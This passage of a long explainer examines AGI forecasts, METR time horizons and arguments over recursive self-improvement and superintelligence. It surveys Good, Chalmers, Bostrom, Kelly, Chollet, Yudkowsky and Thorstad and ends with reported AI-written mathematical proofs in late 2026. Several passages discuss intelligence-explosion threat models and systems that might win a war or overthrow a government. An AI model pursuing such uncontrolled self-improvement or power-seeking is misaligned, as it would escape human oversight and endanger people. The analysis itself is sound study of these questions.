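| The 2026 expert panel | Beat the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of non-physical tasks in every such job | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The last two rows are harder to reconcile. The 2030 date comes from participants in an exercise to forecast AI progress in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews the results. A system that beats humans at every cognitive task would also beat a good professional at 90% of them, so the third standard should take at least as long to reach as the fourth, but the participants expected it 20 years sooner. The panel's cost limit and majority requirement could explain some of the delay, but probably not two decades. The two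 groups also disagree about how fast AI will progress. People who volunteer for an exercise on AI progress may be more optimistic about its speed than a panel that includes economists.

People with different long-term forecasts may still agree about the next year's test results. Epoch AI analyzed the same 2025 exercise and found that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A better definition of AGI wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is largely about what follows from high scores, such as whether a model that does well on programming tests will soon transform the economy.

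Some forecasts are too vague to check even after the deadline. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. At that deadline, people could still have disagreed about whether he was right, depending on whether they judged intelligence by calculus or by learning to drive in twenty hours. Dario Amodei's forecast is a little clearer. He expected systems by 2026 or 2027 that would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", but he would still need to say which things count.

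### Forecasting something other than AGI

One remedy is to predict specific achievements. Grace and colleagues did this with 39 tasks, including folding laundry and building a payment website. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. Forecasters can check most such predictions without defining intelligence, and can learn from their mistakes. AI Futures Project reported that participants' forecasts for 2025 had been about right on benchmarks, but had underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention.

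A list of tasks doesn't show how well a system handles tasks that aren't on it. Forecasters can also be right about every task on the list without knowing whether a single system can do them all.

Another remedy is to forecast economic effects, which matter to people whether or not anyone calls the cause AGI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants can check their forecasts of growth and employment against official statistics. But those statistics also depend on interest rates, wars and laws, and companies can take years to adopt a technology that already works. Grace and colleagues also point out that AI might transform the economy without being general.

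METR estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

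A forecaster who expects steady doubling can calculate future horizons:

horizon after m months = horizon now × 2^(m ÷ doubling time in months)

A horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is a little over six doublings from 27 hours. It would arrive in the autumn of 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in mid-2030 at seven months. Two people who give those dates disagree about the speed of progress, and they can see within a year whose forecast is doing better.

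The expert panel's forecast has already had such a check. In April 2026 the longest horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%, was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, and the public expected it by 2037. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had reached three hours and six minutes. Progress was running ahead of the experts' forecast, and people could see this without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

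Time horizons also leave out a lot. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that researchers can check. A model that fails half the time may be useless for work in which mistakes have serious consequences. A long horizon also doesn't show whether a model can comfort a patient, fix a boiler or remember a colleague's name next month. The measure is getting harder to use because researchers have to find out how long people take, and few skilled programmers can spend a year on a test.

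People still have to decide what the measurements imply. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a small pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. Participants considered hypothetical results about AI's ability to do AI research and predicted how much progress would accelerate and how society would change. Some people think automating this research would transform the economy, but others are skeptical. A number of hours is much clearer to forecast than AGI, but it can't replace AGI for someone deciding whether to retrain or what a government should prepare for.

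### A vague destination

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the term "AGI" against the complaint that it is too vague. He argued that a vague destination is clear enough from far away, and that its vagueness matters only on approach. A family driving from Rome to Paris can agree on the route across the Alps before deciding whether the suburbs count as Paris. The policy researcher Helen Toner similarly describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She thinks the term was more useful in the past, and notes that people announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still think it is a decade or more away.

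Suppose AI will meet the strictest common definition of AGI five years after it meets the loosest. For a forecaster 40 years before AI meets the loosest definition, using the strictest one instead lengthens the wait from 40 years to 45, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty about technology. For a forecaster one year before, it lengthens the wait from one year to six.

The 2019 survey supports Irving, since respondents gave about the same date for "every or almost every task" as for "every task" when both seemed 40 years away. The gap between tasks and occupations, which was already 45 years versus 120 in 2016, is a weak counterexample. Both definitions were fairly precise and should have described nearly the same event, so the gap probably came from how people understood the questions, not from a blurred boundary around AGI.

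Irving's argument also implies that people should now be more careful with the term "AGI". In 2016, a university deciding whether to train more AI safety researchers could have made the same choice whether AGI was due in 2061 or 2066. A gap of a few years matters more to a legislature writing a law in December 2026 to take effect in 2029. If Legg and Hassabis are both right, the law would come too late for a system that can do typical human mental work, but perhaps just in time for one with the full range of human abilities.

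## Whether superintelligence is possible under different definitions of intelligence

Some critics think "smarter than people" has no clear meaning, so there is no event for AI forecasters to predict. They argue that if intelligence isn't one quantity, a machine can't have far more of it than we do. This is a serious objection to any argument that relies on a scale of intelligence, but a much weaker one to an argument that requires only that machines do particular things better than people.

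### A machine that designs machines

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument for superintelligence in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than any person could. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes his forecast that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

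Good was wrong about the date, but his definition doesn't require a scale of intelligence. It compares a machine with people one activity at a time, and his argument then uses only the activity of designing machines. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) had given an even simpler version, in which people can put a machine to work "designing an even better machine" once it is good enough. On this version, a machine could start the process even if it were very bad at other activities, such as writing poetry.

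If every machine can design a better one, machines will keep improving, but that isn't enough for an "explosion", because the improvements could be tiny or take decades.

### Three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's argument so that critics could see which step they were rejecting. Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that:

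1. People will eventually build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

He adds to each premise the condition that nothing such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest gets in the way.

Chalmers gives two main reasons to believe the first premise. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. And if the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Philosophers such as John Searle have objected that a simulated brain might behave correctly without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining intelligence purely by behavior for this argument. He says a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was truly intelligent.

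The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Simulating a brain may not be either, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. So the premise depends on whether the first human-level AI will come from a method like machine learning, or will at least help people find one.

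Today's large language models do come from machine learning, which supports Chalmers. It would be a strange coincidence if the method stopped working just as it reached human level, though a critic could argue that it will. Ben Goertzel told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point".

### When better machines become an explosion

The third premise needs much more support than the other two. Chalmers supports it with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but none gets more than about 21% above the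 starting point.

Whether the gains shrink can also depend on the scale. Suppose four generations of machines score 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 on some test, a tenfold increase each time. The logarithms of those scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5, so on a logarithmic scale the gains are 50%, 33% and 25%. The same machines' progress looks explosive on the first scale but slows down on the second. Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one. He therefore limits it to measures that fit our intuitive judgments, which brings back the problem of whose intuitions to use.

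He also offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability, G, and people must be able to build machines that have more of it than they do. Increases in G must bring proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. Large enough increases in G must also bring increases in some other ability, H, that people care about. For example, G might be programming ability and H might be scientific reasoning. If these conditions hold and nothing interferes, G will increase explosively and H will increase as a result.

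This is a good answer to anyone who thinks general intelligence is a myth, because programming ability is much more definite. Whether H follows is a separate factual question for each ability. For example, Chalmers finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy. But his argument still depends on measurement, since "proportionately" only means something if people can say that one machine is 10% better at programming than another.

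### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than people at mental work "in virtually all domains of interest". Like Good, he compares performance field by field. Because the definition says "virtually all", a system could be worse than people at a few things and still qualify.

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organized so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

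Speed and collective superintelligence don't need a scale of intelligence. If a company could run a million copies of one good engineer at a hundred times normal speed, they would finish most projects that don't depend on slow experiments far sooner than any existing team. Nobody would have to decide how intelligent the group was. Quality superintelligence is harder to define without a scale, because "vastly smarter" is exactly the phrase that critics find unclear. (Chalmers doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, so the copied engineers might not be AI++ in his sense.)

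Elsewhere in the book Bostrom does rely on a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote his account of a system rising from far below the "human baseline" to parity with one person, then to parity with all of humanity combined. He also gives an equation for the speed of the rise:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

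Optimization power is the skilled effort that people and machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much effort a unit of improvement takes. The equation can't give a number until somebody chooses the unit of improvement.

| Claim | What someone must be able to compare or measure |
|---|---|
| Good's 1965 definition | Performance at each intellectual activity |
| Good's 1959 argument | Skill at designing machines |
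| Chalmers's AI++ | Distances in intelligence, such as that from a mouse to a person |
| Chalmers's version without intelligence | Proportionate gains in one ability, such as programming |
| Bostrom's definition | Performance in nearly every field |
| Bostrom's equation | Units of intelligence |

### Squirrels and center fielders

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the best-known objection to a single scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He thinks people imagine intelligence as a ladder, just as they once imagined evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, far more than any person could, but its other mental abilities are weak compared with ours. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and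 that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that combining the dimensions into a total doesn't solve the problem, because the total depends on the weights, as with the AGI Score, and other weights may be just as reasonable. They add that without some way of ordering systems by intelligence, it makes no sense to say that intelligence is growing exponentially.

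The computer scientist Ed Felten accepted for the sake of argument that intelligence has many dimensions, but rejected Kelly's conclusion. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he noted that playing center field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and is therefore a better center fielder, whatever weight anyone gives each skill.

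An invented example with five abilities shows how far this reply goes. Higher scores are better.

| Ability | Person | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 90 | 95 |
| Programming | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Planning | 70 | 85 | 75 |
| Reading people's moods | 80 | 85 | 30 |
| Handling objects | 90 | 92 | 5 |

System A beats the person in every row, so it has the higher total under any weights. System B has a lower plain average than the person, 59 to 70, but it scores higher, 69 to 66, if mathematics, programming and planning count double. To say whether B is more intelligent than the person, or whether A is more intelligent than B, one has to defend a set of weights.

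For some purposes that doesn't matter. Suppose designing better AI systems depends only on mathematics, programming and planning. System B is better than the person at all three, so it would be the better designer however those skills are weighted, and Good's process could begin with a machine that can't read a face or pick up a cup. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls such lopsided systems "savants" and argues that AI need not resemble a person before it becomes superintelligent. Forecasters who assume human-like AGI must come first could miss a system like B.

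Felten's reply has limits. A reader of his post objected that everyone knows which skills a center fielder needs, but there is no agreed list for intelligence. A longer list also makes it harder for a system to beat people at everything on it. If a system has a 90% chance of beating people at each ability, and the chances are independent, it has about a 59% chance of beating them at all of five abilities, but only a 0.5% chance at all of fifty. Real abilities aren't independent, since a better model usually improves at many things at once, but a long enough list will probably still include something that people do better. That is a good reason for the word "virtually" in Bostrom's definition.

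Kelly also argues that a mind can't be the best at everything, because engineers always have to make trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife, for example, does many jobs, but none of them very well. But a superintelligence only needs to outperform people, not every specialized machine, and people are also generalists, with brains that have to fit inside a skull.

### A human brain in an octopus

François Chollet, who later defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, objected in 2017 that intelligence doesn't exist in a brain alone, because a brain is one piece of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thought the environment, not the brain, was then limiting human intelligence. Crivello quotes Chollet's summary of his essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

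He asked what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus. The brain is built for hands that grab and eyes on a moving head, so it might not survive a few days. He added that children who grow up without human culture never develop human intelligence. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when we average its performance over every possible problem.

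The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His answer to the theorem uses a coin that may be biased. A very specialized predictor always says that heads has a 73% chance. A more general predictor follows a rule named after the mathematician Laplace:

chance of heads next = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

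After 150 heads and 75 tails, the Laplace rule gives heads about a 67% chance. Its estimate will get close to the true chance within a few hundred flips, whether that chance is 73% or 7%. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, the Laplace rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person notices the pattern and soon predicts every flip.

The theorem is correct, but it gives every possible sequence equal weight. If all sequences were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next flip. Our world has patterns, so some methods work on more of the problems we meet than others do. Yudkowsky points out that people have walked on the Moon, although we didn't evolve there, because the same laws of physics apply.

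Chollet is right that no mind works without the right surroundings, but this doesn't rule out a superintelligence, because AI has surroundings too. Developers train models on much of what people have written and connect them to other people's computers. Human teaching isn't always necessary, either. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days by playing itself, without studying human games, and became far better than any person. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this doesn't prove that a machine could rebuild science in the same way.

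If the environment is the bottleneck, though, a more intelligent AI might still have to wait for factories, laboratories and people. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden intelligence explosion, the subject of Chollet's title, but it doesn't show that machines can't become much more capable than people over fifty years.

### Whether people are general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues take Chollet's point about specialization further. They argue that human intelligence isn't general at all, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are unable to do. The paper's best example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is good at chess compared with other people, but cheap programs play far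 better, so the paper concludes that humans are bad at chess.

LeCun had been making this case before the paper appeared. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which covers every computable environment. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis thinks a human brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. He called brains "extremely general", and Elon Musk agreed with him.

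Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, a row of 20 on-off switches has 1,048,576 possible settings, so an arbitrary rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to each setting is a list of over a million answers. Almost all such rules have no pattern, so nobody could learn one in an afternoon.

Hassabis's defense establishes very little, because by the same reasoning nearly every computer ever sold is general. A person with unlimited paper and patience can carry out any computer program by hand, but a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory can run any program too. The counting argument can't show that people are more specialized than any AI that anyone could build, because every physical machine can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. It also counts rules that almost nobody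 wants to learn, such as a list of a million random answers.

The important question is how many useful things a mind can learn in the time it has, and the two sides disagree about this less than they seem to. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can learn a very wide range of skills, but they mainly object to calling that range "general".

They don't deny that superintelligence is possible. They propose a goal called superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. This is stricter than Bostrom's definition because it covers every human task instead of virtually all of them, but looser because the AI only has to be able to learn the tasks, not perform them already. They expect separate, specialized AIs to do these tasks, and write that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be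 the one that folds laundry. A well-organized set of these AIs might count as Bostrom's collective superintelligence.

### Definitions and test scores

Bender considers the word "intelligence" ill-defined. If she is right, "superintelligence" is no clearer, and neither is a human baseline that rises to "strong superintelligence". But her objection doesn't affect Good's 1959 argument, which is about designing machines, or the three rows of the table in which System B wins. To extend the objection to these, a critic would have to show that programming is ill-defined too.

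Bender has another objection that would apply even then. She argues that claims about what AI systems can do extrapolate from scores on particular, finite tests, and that the scores don't support those claims without a theory of how the system gets its answers. Every number in the table of abilities is based on a test of this kind, so a score of 90 for planning might come from a hundred puzzles that have little to do with running a project.

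This is a reason to look for evidence beyond tests, such as whether the software a system writes works or its plans succeed. Bender's demand for a theory seems too strict as a general rule, because we trust experienced pilots without a theory of how their brains land planes. But we know from long experience that people who pass a pilot's exam can usually fly in weather that wasn't on it. AI systems fail in less familiar ways, so we need more evidence to back up their test scores than we do for a pilot's.

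### Thorstad's objections to rapid growth

Someone could accept all the definitions so far and still doubt that AI will improve explosively. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. But he argues against the claim that AI's intelligence will then grow faster and faster until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude.

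He argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, partly because fast growth often stops. A famous model published in 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion has the same general shape. In this model, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

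Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, a billion dollars produced less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip from 1971 to 2014, but their research became eighteen times less productive, so they had to spend far more on it.

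A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be shortened, the program can become at most ten times faster, however much the rest speeds up. Improving AI takes factories, minerals and electricity as well as software, so even a highly intelligent designer may have to wait for a power station to be built.

Finally, Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows in step with computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains. The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly told Kelly that each new level of ability takes exponentially more effort to add.

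Chalmers offered little evidence against such doubts. He noted that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet it was enough for one to design a computer and the other "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also concerns skill at design, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to invent a computer.

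Thorstad's argument is strong against an explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude, but it applies much less to a shorter burst. He accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know now. He also complained that nobody had supplied a plausible measure on which AI's performance was growing exponentially. METR's time horizons, which double every few months, are now a reasonable candidate, at least for software. But companies have also been putting far more computing power into their models over the same period.

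Progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of research. Suppose doubling the efficiency of AI software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. If the next doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time, and progress will accelerate. If the next doubling takes three times as much work, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow.

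*Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, assumes that doubling effective computing power roughly doubles research effort. A commenter objected that a thousand copies of one AI would share the same blind spots, unlike a thousand people with different training. The co-author replied that copies of a talented researcher could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates. Both points are plausible, and an experiment could test them by comparing a large team of identical agents with a mixed team of the same size.

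Davidson and his co-author also separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they find easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. A machine could be much better than its designers without becoming infinitely capable in 18 months. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that fast self-improvement could still change AI enough to matter for safety.

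### Prediction and steering

Some researchers try to avoid the argument about intelligence by defining it through results. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it toward a chosen outcome. A driver predicts that the light will turn red and steers the car to a stop. Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem, except those, such as noughts and crosses, where people have little room to improve.

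This definition has the advantage of not requiring a machine to think as people do, be conscious or have a high IQ. It can also apply to a group. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky wrote that it matters little whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, as long as it behaves from the outside as if it were pursuing a goal.

But this definition still has the problem of many dimensions. One system might predict the shapes of proteins better than any person but be worse at predicting elections, so someone still has to list the problems that "almost every kind" covers. Steering also raises Chollet's problem, because success depends on the position a mind starts from. A president can steer more of the world than a cleverer clerk can. To compare their intelligence, an evaluator would have to give both the same powers, information and time, and decide which powers those should be.

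The dispute disappears when the outcome is specific. Someone who thinks "intelligence" is meaningless can still ask whether a system could win a war, or overthrow a government as in the Sanders bill. Judging by the table of abilities, a lopsided system like B might be able to. The definition still has to include prediction, because nobody would call the Black Death intelligent even though it killed a large share of Europe's population.

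The drawback, as with the Sanders bill, is that researchers have to judge the most dangerous outcomes from smaller tests. To do so, they need evidence about which abilities those outcomes depend on, which a definition can't provide.

### The proofs of late 2026

Until recently, people arguing over whether machines could far outdo humans at hard intellectual work had to rely on games and forecasts. In November 2026, mathematicians got an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s about which calculations need an impractical number of additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that both companies included versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line.

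On 2 December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, one of the company's internal models found a transformation that doesn't, and the paper explaining it is five pages long.

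People had worked on all three problems for decades or longer without solving them, so AI has now produced mathematics that people had not managed alone. This conclusion doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence or an average of abilities. Bender's objection to test scores doesn't apply either, because a correct proof is itself the achievement being claimed. Kelly asked in 2017 what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence "is not us", and these results provide some, at least in mathematics.

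They leave the other rows of the table blank. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman insight with errors few people would make. They warn that excellent results on one type of task don't justify assumptions about performance on others, and that a silly mistake doesn't prove a lack of broad ability. The proofs also came from different companies and systems, so together they don't show how broad any single model's abilities are.

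Mathematics is also the subject in which thinking alone achieves the most, because neither a mathematician nor a machine has to run experiments to do it. Kelly calls the belief that progress requires only more intelligence "thinkism." His counterexamples are curing cancer and extending life. Nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading existing papers, so researchers have to run experiments, get contradictory results and run more.

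It is also unclear how relevant the proofs are to Good's argument. Designing a better AI takes some mathematics, but also engineering, judgment about which experiments to run, and enough computing power to run them. In Chalmers's terms, mathematical ability may be the G that improves itself or only an H that improves along with it. Researchers could investigate by giving a good human team and the system that settled the invariant subspace problem the same fixed budget and the same year-old model to improve.
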